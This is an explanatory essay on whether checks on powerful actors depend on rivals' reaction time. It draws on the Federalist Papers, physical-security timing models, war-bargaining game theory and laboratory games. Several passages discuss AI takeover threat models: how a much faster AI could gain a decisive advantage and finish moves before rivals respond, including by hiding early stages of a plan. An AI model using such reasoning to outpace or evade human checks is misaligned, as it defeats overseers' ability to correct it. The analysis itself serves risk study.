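# Whether the balance of power depends on rivals having time to react

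## The claim that slowness keeps powerful organizations in check

A balance of power exists when no actor can impose its will on all the others, because they can resist it singly or together. Writers on international relations mostly use the phrase for states, but it also fits companies and branches of government. A check is anything that lets others stop, reverse or punish a powerful actor's move, such as a court order, a rival alliance, a boycott or a soldier's refusal to fire. Most accounts of why checks work concern law, or who holds the money and the weapons. A less familiar account is that large organizations move slowly, so competitors, regulators and publics can notice a bid for dominance and answer it before it becomes irreversible. If that is right, an organization that stopped being slow, for instance by handing most of its work to AI, might escape checks that have held for centuries.

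### Corporations as a counterexample

Companies and states outperform every individual at many tasks, such as designing airliners, and many of them want more power than they have, yet none rules the world. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses this fact to object to the standard argument that advanced AI threatens human survival (an "x-risk", or existential risk). The argument, as she outlines it, is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that most of the goals they might end up with would be very bad for people, and that systems that capable could take control of the future, either rapidly or by accumulating resources. Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Companies pursue goals, nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals humanity would choose, and companies can do far more than single people can. She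 grants that a couple of pieces do not carry over, but the altered argument still ends with companies seizing the future, which hardly anyone expects. She concludes that the original argument "proves too much about corporations".

Grace does not conclude that AI is safe. She says anyone who accepts the argument in the case of AI should name whatever restrains companies and add it to the argument, so that it applies to AI but not to companies. She offers three candidates, none of which is slowness: companies consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat; companies are not smart enough; and companies are not coherent enough.

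One reply is that companies are the wrong comparison. The governments of the United States and China are much larger than any company, and governments have a much worse record. They have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people. Companies might have done similar things if governments had let them, but no government would allow a company its own nuclear weapons. The reply weakens Grace's objection but doesn't remove it, because no government has ever ruled everybody either. It also suggests that states are more informative cases than companies. A company may behave well only because a stronger organization stands over it, but a state has nothing above it, so only its rivals or its own people can restrain it.

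### Throughput and latency

Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, gives an answer that does rest on slowness. He first asks in what sense a company is smarter than a person. Its specialists together cover more fields than one person could, but in each field the company is no better than its best specialist. A company can also collect many suggestions and keep the best, which Miles modeled in a toy simulation. If the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of two ideas averages about 111, the best of a hundred about 150 and the best of a thousand about 165. (Miles quotes lower figures, around 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which fit a standard deviation nearer 10, but the gains shrink in the same way.) Even this overstates what companies can do, because colleagues tend to make the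 same mistakes and someone in charge has to recognize the best idea.

Then he turns to speed. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers much faster than one, since each can take a hundred. But they cannot divide up a simulation of a thousand seconds this way, because whoever works on second 100 needs the result for second 99. Most real work falls between these two cases. Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the limit. If a fraction *s* of a job must happen in sequence and *N* workers split the rest perfectly, the job takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*N* of the time one worker would need. When a tenth of the job is sequential, even a million workers finish it less than ten times as fast as one would.

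This leads Miles to distinguish throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, from latency, the time one decision or task takes from start to finish. A disk full of data sent by post has high throughput but takes a long time to arrive, while an old dial-up connection carries little data but responds quickly. Hiring raises a company's throughput almost without limit but doesn't reduce its latency, because a process cannot finish sooner than its slowest necessary step, and in a company those steps are people reading, talking and deciding. In practice a company usually reacts more slowly than one person would. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why companies are relatively controllable, since even governments sometimes catch up with them. Software with general intelligence might combine high throughput with very low latency, and nobody has dealt with an opponent like that.

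The argument has two weaknesses. First, its limit on latency depends on leaving out companies that use AI, which Miles does to keep the comparison simple. The forum essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organization's information technology as part of the organization, and on that definition human reaction speed limits only the steps that still pass through a human. Second, Miles gives good reasons to think companies are slow but almost no reason to think their slowness keeps them controllable. Governments are slow too, and slowing everyone in a contest equally may not make anyone safer.

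A check that depends on a new response from rivals can work only if their reaction time is shorter than the move's lock-in time. Reaction time is how long rivals need to detect the move, decide on an answer and carry it out. Lock-in time runs from the move's first visible sign to the point after which rivals can no longer undo it. An actor's slowness helps its rivals by lengthening lock-in time, but the rivals' own slowness cancels the benefit by lengthening reaction time. The useful measure should therefore be the speed ratio, which is how many times faster one actor completes a course of action than its rivals would complete the same one.

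Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes this point about relative speed. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he argues that companies have no basic speed advantage over the people in them, "since speed does not parallelize". They face other companies of equal size, larger alliances, governments, the public and trade partners they need, all made up of people who think at the same speed. An AI that thought much faster would end that parity. Suppose that one AI project leads the next by two months. That is a short lead when humans do the work on both sides, but it could be an enormous one for a system that does years of thinking in that time. Such a lead might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate all rivals. How likely that is depends partly on whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level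 AI to AI far beyond it, is fast or slow.

Yudkowsky treats speed as only one of the differences between an AI and a company, though. He also expects an AI to run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly and to devise tactics no human has imagined. And he thinks companies behave partly because their managers, whatever the company's speed, personally face the law and public opinion. An executive who had a competitor's chief murdered would risk prison, while the shareholders would collect much of the gain.

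The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, companies have only a limited form of the collective kind. However many people work together, they will never write an operating system in a minute. A reader commenting on the site's article *Are corporations superintelligent* disagreed and saw no reason why a sufficiently clever organization of people could not achieve even the speed kind. That looks wrong for fresh thinking, but an organization can act faster than its members can think by doing the thinking beforehand and storing the result as a plan or an automatic rule.

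### Hamilton's argument of 1787

The comparison of companies with AI is fairly recent. In 2017, the novelist Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "slow AIs" (Boing Boing, 2017). He meant this as a warning about machines that pursue growth above everything else. The idea that would-be tyrants need time, which their victims can use, is much older.

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 26*, in December 1787, that schemes against the liberties of a large community "require time to mature them for execution". He was answering critics who feared that the proposed United States Constitution would let the federal government keep an army in peacetime. An army big enough to threaten the country could grow only in stages, he argued, so Congress and the executive would have to keep up the conspiracy for years, through elections every two years, without one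 new member exposing it. They could not hide it either, because nobody could explain such an army in a time of deep peace, and its growth would reveal the plot. The Constitution also bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, which gives the opposition a regular occasion to raise the alarm.

Hamilton conceded one exception. No constitution could help if a war or rebellion had already forced the country to raise a huge army and its commander then turned it on the public. Everyone could have seen the build-up, but nobody would have had reason to object until it was too late. This complicates any theory that visibility protects people, because rivals need to know what a move is for as well as see it happening.

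Four days later, in *The Federalist 28*, Hamilton came close to stating the relative version. He argued that usurpers in a single small state can often crush resistance before it forms, because they learn of preparations quickly, move their troops quickly, and face citizens with no separate government to organize them. In a large union, the state legislatures would "discover the danger at a distance", write to one another and combine their forces. If the federal army subdued one state, the distant ones could gather fresh troops in the meantime. The comparison illustrates the idea well but is a poor test of it, because the larger country gives resisters more people and legislatures ready to lead them, as well as more time.

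### Slowness from size, from rules and from consent

People who say that power moves slowly often treat three different causes of delay as one. One cause is size. An army has to call up its men, feed them and put them on trains, as the governments of 1914 knew, and no decree can make this instantaneous. Better technology and planning shorten the process, so this is the delay a faster actor can most directly reduce.

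Other delays exist because rules require them. A legislature may have to wait between two votes on a bill, or a company between announcing a merger and completing it. Thinking faster does not shorten a mandatory thirty-day wait, but a faster actor can prepare more in that time than its opponents can, and it may also gain the means to ignore the rule.

Requiring a second person's consent is a separate check from slowness, although it often looks like delay from outside. Two officers who must both turn a key can do it in seconds. The requirement protects against misuse because one of them might refuse, and it would still do so if both worked a thousand times faster, provided that the second officer still judged independently. When a parliament takes a year to approve a war, the delay, the vote or both may protect the country. Someone who attributes all of that protection to the delay may wrongly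 expect faster decisions to remove it.

### Other reasons why checks might hold

The fact that no company or state rules the world is weak evidence that rivals' time to react matters, because at least three other explanations also predict it.

One explanation that doesn't depend on slowness is that resources are too dispersed for anybody to overpower everybody else. James Madison made this argument in *The Federalist 46*, in January 1788. He reckoned that a country could support a standing army of at most about one percent of its population, which for the United States then meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. They would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens. When one side outnumbers the other by more than sixteen to one, it hardly matters who moves first. Madison also thought it absurd that the public would watch the "gathering storm" of a military buildup for years and keep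 paying for it. Constituting America's commentary on *Federalist No. 46* says he was right about this for roughly a century and a half, noting that the country quickly demobilized its large armies after the Civil War and the First World War. The United States has since kept a large and heavily armed peacetime force without falling under military rule, so the numerical advantage Madison described cannot be the only restraint.

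Dispersed resources also have to be combined before they can check a powerful actor. States do this by balancing, which means arming or allying against an actor that threatens to dominate, and this takes time. Hamilton's small state raises the same problem for Madison's calculation. Its citizens also outnumber the usurpers, but they lose because they cannot organize soon enough. Dispersion and time are therefore partly competing explanations and partly complementary ones. Timing should matter less as the advantage in numbers grows.

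A second explanation is that powerful actors depend on other people's cooperation. David Hume gave the classic statement in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his soldiers. Madison also relied on this dependence when he listed refusal to cooperate with federal officers among the states' means of resistance. Dependence can restrain the states too. Constituting America credits the end of formal Southern resistance to school desegregation more to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which cut off federal education money to segregated schools, than to presidents sending troops.

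If Hume is right, a ruler who acted overnight would still fail if the guards stayed at home. People need little time to react if each can refuse alone, but much more if they dare to refuse only together. An actor that replaced its soldiers and clerks with AI would become faster and less dependent on consent at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, lists takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence among the dangers of rapid AI progress. After such a takeover, it would be hard to tell whether speed or independence from consent had made it possible.

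The third explanation is the standing response, which is prepared in advance and needs little or no new decision. Examples are a nuclear force that can survive a first strike and retaliate, and an automatic halt to trading when prices plunge. Standing responses matter most against a fait accompli, a gain seized so quickly that rivals must either accept it or fight to reverse it. Where they work, rivals have already deliberated and need only recognize the trigger. But standing responses cover only moves that somebody foresaw, and a quick opponent may find a different one.

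### What would count as evidence

If the balance of power depends heavily on rivals having time to react, then changing that time should change outcomes even when resources stay the same. Players in a laboratory game who can see and answer a rival's move should restrain that rival better than players who learn of it too late. Attempts to seize power should succeed more often when they finish before opponents can organize. A mandatory delay should defeat some moves even if it gives nobody a veto, because opponents have time to go to court, call a vote or find a rival bidder. In markets or networks where one side has become many times faster than the other, the slower side should have lost control unless it already had responses in place.

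The claim would be weaker if rivals had years of clear warning and did nothing, since lack of time would not explain their inaction. It would also be weaker if rapid seizures of power collapsed anyway because officials refused to obey. Evidence that extra time often made things worse would count against the claim even more. A state that sees a rival growing may attack while it still can, because the rival cannot credibly promise to show restraint once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and early warning can make it worse.

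The historical record is also a biased sample. Plotters who expect to be caught mostly never begin, so the cases where slowness protected people best may have left no record, and the attempts historians can study over-represent plotters who thought they could move fast enough. No past actor has been a thousand times faster than its rivals at every kind of work, so the record covers only small speed advantages, or large ones in narrow fields.

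## Formal models of when a rival can respond in time

### Alarms, barriers and guards

People who protect buildings worked out the timing problem decades ago. A locked door usually only delays a determined intruder, and the delay helps only if guards already know about the break-in and can arrive before the intruder finishes.

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a way to calculate the probability that guards would respond soon enough to interrupt an intruder. The method, developed at Sandia Laboratories in the United States, was simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, compared two other ways of scoring a security system and found both inadequate. One adds up all the delay on an intruder's path, even if nobody has noticed the intruder. The other adds up the chances of detection,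 including detection that comes too late for anyone to act. They preferred "timely detection", the probability of detecting the intruder while the delay left on the path still exceeds the guards' response time. They call the last place on the path where this is possible the critical detection point.

Their example is a saboteur who must get through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door to destroy a pump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wall takes two minutes to breach, the inner door one minute and the pump a minute and a half, while the guards need three minutes to arrive. The guards arrive in time if the alarm sounds when the saboteur starts on the wall, which leaves four and a half minutes, but not if it first sounds at the inner door, which leaves two and a half. A better sensor on the inner door would therefore be wasted money. A thicker fence would be too if nobody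 notices the saboteur before the wall, because delay before detection gives the guards no extra time. American nuclear security instructors still teach this rule. "Delay after detection" is the first principle listed in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025).

Whitehead and colleagues add two qualifications that also matter outside power plants. An alarm counts as detection only after a person has judged it real. Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight, so analysts have to estimate their chance of winning separately.

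Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied the same reasoning to computer networks. Under the rule *P* > *D* + *R*, a system is secure if its protection lasts longer than detection and reaction combined. In a later magazine article, Schwartau argued that nobody can measure how long a network's defenses will hold, so a cautious owner should set *P* to zero and ask how much damage an attacker could do in the time *D* + *R*. If a network takes 10 seconds to detect an attack, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes to get that person to a keyboard and two minutes to fix the problem, an intruder has nine minutes and ten seconds to do damage. Schwartau had also seen companies almost come to a halt during attacks because nobody had agreed beforehand what staff were allowed to do.

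Military strength does not make up for a slow response. In February 2014, a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian airliner and landed it in Geneva just after six in the morning. No Swiss fighter escorted it because the Swiss air force did not start work until eight.

### The break-even speed ratio

The same comparison applies to a bid for dominance. Lock-in time corresponds to the delay left on the intruder's path, and reaction time corresponds to the time the guards need to do everything required of them after the first alarm.

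If a move has lock-in time *K* at the rivals' pace, an actor working *S* times faster completes it in *K*/*S*. Rivals with reaction time *R* can stop the move only if *K*/*S* > *R*, or equivalently *S* < *K*/*R*. The break-even speed ratio is therefore *K*/*R*, the lock-in time divided by the reaction time.

A hypothetical company sets out to control the whole supply of an essential component. At ordinary speed, it needs 24 months from the first visible sign to make its position irreversible. Its competitors and regulators need 6 months to detect the plan, 8 to decide on a response and 6 to carry it out, or 20 in all, so they can stop it with four months to spare. The break-even ratio is only 24/20, or 1.2, so a company more than a fifth faster would finish before they could stop it.

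If the rivals decide on their response in advance, this eliminates the 8 months of deciding, so their reaction time falls to 12 months and the break-even ratio rises to 2. With a standing response that takes only 2 months from start to finish, the check holds up to a ratio of 12. Without any preparation, the rivals would have the same protection only if the move they were responding to took 20 years.

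The figure of 1.2 is specific to this example, and it is low because the rivals have little slack. If the move took ten years, they would have a ratio of 6 without any preparation. The safety margin depends on the slack, not on how large or rich the rivals are.

Real cases are more complicated in at least three ways. First, an actor can shorten lock-in time without working faster by hiding the early stages. If the company buys in secret for the first ten months, its rivals have 14 months from the first visible sign, so a 20-month response comes too late even if the company works no faster. Second, an actor does not speed up every step equally. If 6 of the 24 months are a fixed wait, the move takes 6 + 18/*S* months. A 2-month response then always succeeds, however fast the company becomes, but a 20-month response still fails once *S* reaches about 1.3. Third, nobody knows these times exactly,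 which is why Bennett's method gives probabilities. Greater speed would normally reduce the rivals' chances gradually rather than eliminate them at a single point.

### Punishment that arrives late

Rivals who cannot stop a move may still deter it by threatening to punish it afterwards. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players choose again and again whether to cooperate or cheat.

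Suppose a player earns *c* a year while everyone cooperates, *t* a year while it cheats unpunished, and *p* a year once the others punish it, where *t* > *c* > *p*. Punishment begins *L* years after the cheating starts and never stops. The player discounts the future at a rate *r* a year, so income due in *x* years is worth e^(−*rx*) of its face value today.

Cooperating forever is then worth *c*/*r*. Cheating is worth *t*(1 − e^(−*rL*))/*r* for the unanswered years, plus *p*e^(−*rL*)/*r* for all the years after them. Cooperation is at least as good when *c* ≥ *t* − (*t* − *p*)e^(−*rL*). Solving for the lag gives

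*L* ≤ (1/*r*) ln[(*t* − *p*)/(*t* − *c*)].

With *t* = 5, *c* = 3, *p* = 1 and a discount rate of 0.1 a year, the longest lag that still deters cheating is about 6.9 years. If the cheater's effective discount rate is ten times higher, the limit falls to about 0.69 years, or just over eight months. The higher rate would apply to an actor that does ten years' work in one calendar year and discounts by work done rather than by calendar time. But a machine that cared as much about the next century as about the next week would have a very low discount rate however fast it ran, so even a distant punishment would deter it.

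A harsher punishment can make up for a slower response. If punishment leaves the cheater with −5 a year instead of 1, the tolerable lag at the original discount rate grows from 6.9 years to about 16. A larger gain from cheating shortens the lag, so doubling *t* to 10 while keeping the punishment payoff at 1 cuts it from 6.9 years to about 2.5. Experimenters can test these predictions by varying how soon players may respond.

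All this assumes that the punishment eventually arrives. If the cheater locks in its gains after two years and nobody can punish it after that, a limit of 6.9 years is irrelevant. A very patient actor might then be the most dangerous kind, since it would value a permanent win the most.

The formula also implies that a quicker response has no downside, because it assumes everyone can tell cheating from honest behavior. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce dropped that assumption in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), which studies partners who see only noisy signs of each other's conduct. They separated three changes that have the same effect when everyone sees clearly: a lower interest rate, shorter gaps between decisions, and faster reporting of information. With noisy signs, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the other two changes hurt it when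 the rate is already low.

Suppose an alarm rings in 10 percent of months when a partner is honest and in 50 percent of months when the partner cheats. If the others punish after any single alarm, they will punish an honest partner in about 27 percent of three-month periods. If they punish only after three alarms in a row, they will punish an honest partner in one three-month period in a thousand and catch a persistent cheat in one in eight. Three alarms in a row are 125 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest partner, compared with five times for a single alarm.

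Waiting leaves cheating unanswered for three months, and the punishment must be harsher because it comes less often. Waiting therefore makes sense when lock-in is far off and false alarms are harmful. If lock-in is near, rivals may have to act on evidence they know to be poor, and responding automatically to the first alarm will sometimes punish an innocent party.

### Shifts too fast to bargain over

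The models so far assume that rivals want to respond, and ask only whether they can do so in time. Political scientists who study war ask what rivals will choose to do with the time they have. Fighting destroys things, so there should always be some division of the spoils that both sides prefer to a war. These political scientists therefore start by asking why rivals don't simply agree on one.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models how the speed of a power shift affects whether two sides fight. The sides divide a pie of size 1 in every round. Either can fight instead, and the winner gets all the later pies, but fighting destroys a fraction *d* of them. Side 1 is growing stronger. To keep side 2 from attacking today, side 1 must offer it at least as much as it could win by fighting. Side 1 can hand over the whole current pie, but the commitment problem limits how much of the later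 ones it can credibly promise.

Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what each side could secure by fighting now, and *M*₁′ what side 1 could secure by fighting in the next round. Let *B* be the value of all the pies together, and δ the weight both sides give to the next round compared with this one. The most that side 1 can credibly offer is 1 + δ(*B* − *M*₁′), and side 2 attacks if *M*₂ is greater than that. Since *B* = 1 + δ*B*, this rearranges into Powell's general condition for a breakdown:

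δ*M*₁′ − *M*₁ > *B* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂).

The left side measures how far power shifts in a single round. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting what each rival could get by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift is bigger than the surplus.

In a simpler version, side 1's chance of winning a war rises once by Δ and then stays there. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, the condition for war becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. Suppose war destroys a fifth of everything, so *d* = 0.2 and the condition holds when Δ is above 0.25. If side 1 starts with a 30 percent chance of winning, side 2 can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of a pie per round by attacking now. If side 1's chance then jumps by 0.5 to 80 percent, side 1 can insist on 0.64, which leaves side 2 with at most 0.36, so side 2 attacks before the jump. If the chance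 rises by only 0.05, side 1 can insist on 0.28, side 2 can still hope for as much as 0.72, and the condition for war does not hold.

In Powell's model, both sides move at the same pace, but his condition suggests what might happen if they didn't. A round lasts about as long as the slower side needs to reconsider and act. If the growing side works ten times faster, it can take ten steps of 0.05 in one round, and its rival faces a single shift of 0.5. This extension to unequal speeds is an inference that Powell does not prove. If it is right, a shift that would be manageable at equal speeds could lead to war just because one side is faster.

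The model predicts war here rather than domination by the faster side, because side 2 sees the shift coming and can attack before it happens. Historians often describe German fears about Russia's growing army before 1914 in these terms. Powell finds the same logic where striking first brings an advantage, since a side that talks for another round gives its opponent the chance to strike. If war destroys a fifth of everything, the sides cannot keep the peace when a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it is attacked.

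Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, extended the analysis to shifts that last any number of rounds. He found that slow but persistent shifts can cause war even when each step is below the threshold, sometimes only after a delay. Suppose, continuing with the numbers above, that side 1's chance of winning rises from 30 to 80 percent in ten steps of 0.05, one per round, and that each side values the next round at 98 percent of the current one. If side 2 attacks at once, it still gets the equivalent of 0.56 of a pie per round. If it waits for the whole shift to finish, it gets less than 0.48, even if side 1 gives it the entire pie in all ten of the early rounds. Side 2 should therefore attack immediately, although no single step comes close to Powell's threshold. Long warning makes this war possible because it lets side 2 foresee the whole shift.

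These models can also produce peace without a balance of power. Powell describes a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. One state keeps demanding just enough to leave the other indifferent between fighting and giving way. As long as small concessions bring only small changes in strength, the two never fight. The losing state has time to respond to each demand, but fighting is never better for it than conceding.

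### Preparations that rivals can see

In his main example, Powell treats the shift in power as something that happens without any government choosing it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts happen because governments decide to build weapons. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, contrasts an Iranian decision to build a nuclear bomb with the growth of the Japanese and German economies in the 1980s, which the United States never saw as a security threat.

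Weapons programs take years to finish, and a stronger rival that sees one can attack before then. A government that expects this won't start the program. Debs and Monteiro therefore conclude, in apparent contrast to Powell, that if everyone can see military investments perfectly, large and rapid shifts in power don't cause wars, because the threat of attack deters governments from making the investments that would produce them.

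In the model, peace also depends on how likely the rival is to detect arming. If the rival would rather fight than let a known program succeed, a state stays unarmed when its chance of escaping detection, multiplied by its gain from arming, is no greater than the cost of the program. For example, if arming is worth 0.4 and costs 0.1, the rival needs at least a 75 percent chance of detecting it. If that chance is only 50 percent and a preventive war destroys 0.2, the state arms two-thirds of the time, and the rival attacks half the time even when it has detected nothing. War then breaks out in two-thirds of cases, and in a quarter of those wars the state that was attacked had not armed.

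Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop a nuclear program that turned out not to exist. The case doesn't fit perfectly, because mistaken certainty can also start a war. In the discussion under Kocher's article, one reply cites the political scientist David Lake's objection that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced the weapons programs were real, which makes it hard to see where the uncertainty was.

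In this account, the delay between the start of a program and its payoff protects the peace. A faster actor would shorten that delay. If it finished before its rivals had confirmed the evidence and struck, the result would be much the same as if they had never detected the program. In Monteiro's summary, states whose investments go undetected may be tempted to present the new distribution of power as a fait accompli, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence.

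Rivals can also see what is happening but misjudge its purpose, the weakness Hamilton conceded in his argument about armies. Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, models a state that drags out talks while it arms or looks for allies. Its opponent sees the delay but can't tell deliberate stalling from illness, bad communications or bureaucracy. In August 1903, Japan and Russia began negotiating over Manchuria. The Russians blamed their slow replies on procedure, illness in the royal family and the Emperor's holidays. Japan put up with this for months, then decided that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces, and went to war in 1904.

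Japan made the opposite mistake in 1915, when it presented China with the Twenty-One Demands. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, stalled through weeks of three-hour meetings by pleading poor health and having his staff serve tea and cigarettes. Meanwhile, he and other diplomats quietly sought foreign support, and by May they had enough to make Japan scale back its demands.

Dong finds that this kind of uncertainty can make war less likely for a while, because the rival tolerates delays that it would attack over if it understood them. Suspicion then builds as the delays continue. Suppose a rival initially sees a 10 percent chance that the other side is stalling, and that honest negotiators run into a delay in half of all rounds while stallers always cause one. The rival should raise its estimate to 18 percent after one delay, 47 percent after three and 78 percent after five. A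 state that needs five rounds to build up its strength therefore takes a serious risk of attack, while one that needs a single round probably gets away with it. This is another way speed could defeat a rival that was watching the whole time.

### Bargaining over the shift itself

When a rapid shift in power risks war, the rising side could offer to slow it down. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) adds this option to a standard two-round model. The two sides negotiate over territory and also over military resources, which determine who would win a war. A state that gives up some of its future strength today no longer has to promise restraint, because it won't be strong enough to break the promise. In the model, the two sides then never go to war, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

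States do bargain in this way. Chadefaux cites demilitarized zones, the Soviet Union's agreement to remove its missiles from Cuba, and the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Some of his other examples are less encouraging. The French prime minister pulled troops back ten kilometers from the German border on July 30, 1914, but the two countries were at war four days later. The victors of the First World War demilitarized the Rhineland in 1919, but German troops were there again by 1936.

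Chadefaux says such bargains can fail. A third country may complicate them, presumably because a state that disarms to reassure one neighbor is also weaker against others. Domestic politics can also hinder them, as can what he calls fungibility, where the same asset provides both wealth and power and its owner can't give up one without the other. Bargaining over things that affect future strength may break down if one side values the future more than the other.

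Large differences in speed would probably make several of these problems worse. Giving up strength reassures a rival only for as long as it would take to rebuild that strength. If rebuilding a fleet takes five years, scrapping one reassures rivals for five years. An actor that could rebuild ten times faster would reassure them for only six months, and they might need longer than that to notice the rebuilding.

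Rivals who can't reach a bargain they trust may instead keep forces ready to respond. They have to pay for those forces every year, and Powell shows that this cost can itself be a reason to fight, because a state may prefer fighting one war to remove a threat over paying to deter it forever.

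## Laboratory games and war games that vary reaction time

If late punishment deters less than prompt punishment, people should cheat more when their partners take longer to respond. Experimenters can test this by using software to vary how soon players see and answer each other's moves while keeping the payoffs the same.

### The prisoner's dilemma in real time

Laboratory experiments that vary reaction time usually use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

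Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play this game for 60 seconds at a time. If both players cooperated throughout, each earned 10 points, worth 50 cents. A player who defected throughout against a cooperator earned 14 or 18 points, depending on the version, and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected throughout, each earned 4 or 8 points.

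In the continuous treatment, players could switch whenever they liked and saw each other's switches almost instantly. Another treatment divided the one-minute game into eight subperiods of 7.5 seconds, and players learned each other's choices only at the end of each subperiod. In the one-shot treatment, they learned them only at the end of the minute. Thirty-eight students played the continuous treatment and thirty played the one-shot treatment. Four other sessions used the eight subperiods. Everyone played 32 games, with a randomly chosen partner each time. The table gives the median share of the game that pairs spent in mutual cooperation from the 13th game on, when behavior had settled down.

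| Points for defecting alone | Points each if both defect | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All versions | | 89.3% | 25.0% | 0% |

In the continuous treatment, the median player answered a defection in 0.62 seconds, about 1 percent of the game, so a defector enjoyed the higher payoff only briefly and gained almost nothing. Offering to cooperate also risked little, because a player whose offer went unanswered could withdraw it at once. Most pairs that didn't cooperate at the start did so within three seconds, and cooperation typically lasted until the last three seconds.

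This is hard to reconcile with the textbook analysis. Both players knew when the game would stop, so neither had a selfish reason to cooperate at the end. If both expect defection at the end, neither has a reason to cooperate just before it, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the start.

Friedman and Oprea argue that this reasoning loses its force when reactions are quick and players don't mind small losses. In the version that awards 18 points for defecting alone and 4 for mutual defection, let τ be the reaction lag as a fraction of the game. A player who waits too long, so that the other defects first, loses (18 + 4 − 10)τ = 12τ points compared with perfect timing. A player who defects too early by an interval *z* loses (10 − 4)(*z* − τ) points. With a lag of 0.01, a player loses 0.12 points by waiting too long and almost 3 by defecting half a game too early.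 With a lag of an eighth, the losses are 1.5 and 2.25 points, so waiting is no longer the obviously safe choice.

With some further assumptions about when players plan to defect, they predict that the median pair will cooperate for a fraction 1 − √2*x*τ/(10 − *y*) of the game, where *x* is the payoff for defecting alone and *y* the payoff for mutual defection. In the same version this comes to 1 − 4.24τ, so predicted cooperation is 96 percent in continuous play, 47 percent with eight subperiods, and zero once the lag τ exceeds about 24 percent of the game.

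They had worked out this explanation after seeing the first results, so they ran three new sessions to test it. Each student in these sessions played games with 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 subperiods. Cooperation never developed with two or four subperiods. With more, it rose almost linearly as the subperiods got shorter, and with one-second subperiods it came close to the level in continuous games. The response-lag formula for repeated games sets a single maximum lag at which cheating is still deterred, but the students' cooperation declined gradually as the lag grew.

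Restraint between rivals isn't always good for other people. Friedman and Oprea mention a computer system from the early 1990s that let airlines quickly monitor and match each other's fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion. A few powerful actors who can respond to each other quickly might also find it easier to collude against everyone else.

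### Pre-empting a rival

A defection in the prisoner's dilemma does little lasting damage, because the pair can go back to cooperating a second later. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, studied a game that is more like a race. Two players each decide when to enter a market. Their combined earnings are highest if both enter 40 percent of the way through the game. But a player who enters earlier has the market alone for a while, and the latecomer earns at a lower rate for the rest of the game. In an example from the players' instructions, someone who waits ten seconds to enter earns about 18 points and the other player about 50.

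Pre-empting means entering just before the other player would. Each player is tempted to pre-empt and fears being pre-empted, so both may enter much too early.

A doctoral thesis by Calford (2016) contains an earlier version of the paper and describes how the two experimenters eliminated reaction time. When a player entered, the game clock stopped for five seconds, roughly ten times as long as players normally needed to react. If the other player entered during the pause, the software treated the two entries as simultaneous. In other sessions the clock kept running, so the players' natural lag of about half a second used up game time. The experimenters varied the importance of this lag by making the game last 10, 60 or 280 seconds, so that half a second was about 5, 0.8 or 0.2 percent of it. Another treatment split a 60-second game into four-second steps and hid each entry until the step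 ended. 274 students at the University of British Columbia took part, including those in some extra sessions with different payoffs.

When the clock stopped, nearly everyone waited for the 40 percent mark, but when the game moved in steps, nearly everyone entered immediately. With natural lags, the median student entered almost immediately in the 10-second game, about 20 percent of the way through the 60-second game, and about 30 percent of the way through the 280-second game. Entering at the 30 percent point earned the players 95 percent of the best joint payoff.

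Strict equilibrium theory predicts immediate entry whenever there is any lag, which was right for the shortest game but wrong for the longer ones. Calford and Oprea think players were unsure what their partners would do and chose the plan they would regret least in the worst case. With a short lag, a player who waits and is pre-empted can follow at once and loses little, whereas a player who enters early may lose a lot. Calford and Oprea settled on this explanation after seeing the results, but it also fits the cooperation rates from the Santa Cruz prisoner's dilemma almost exactly.

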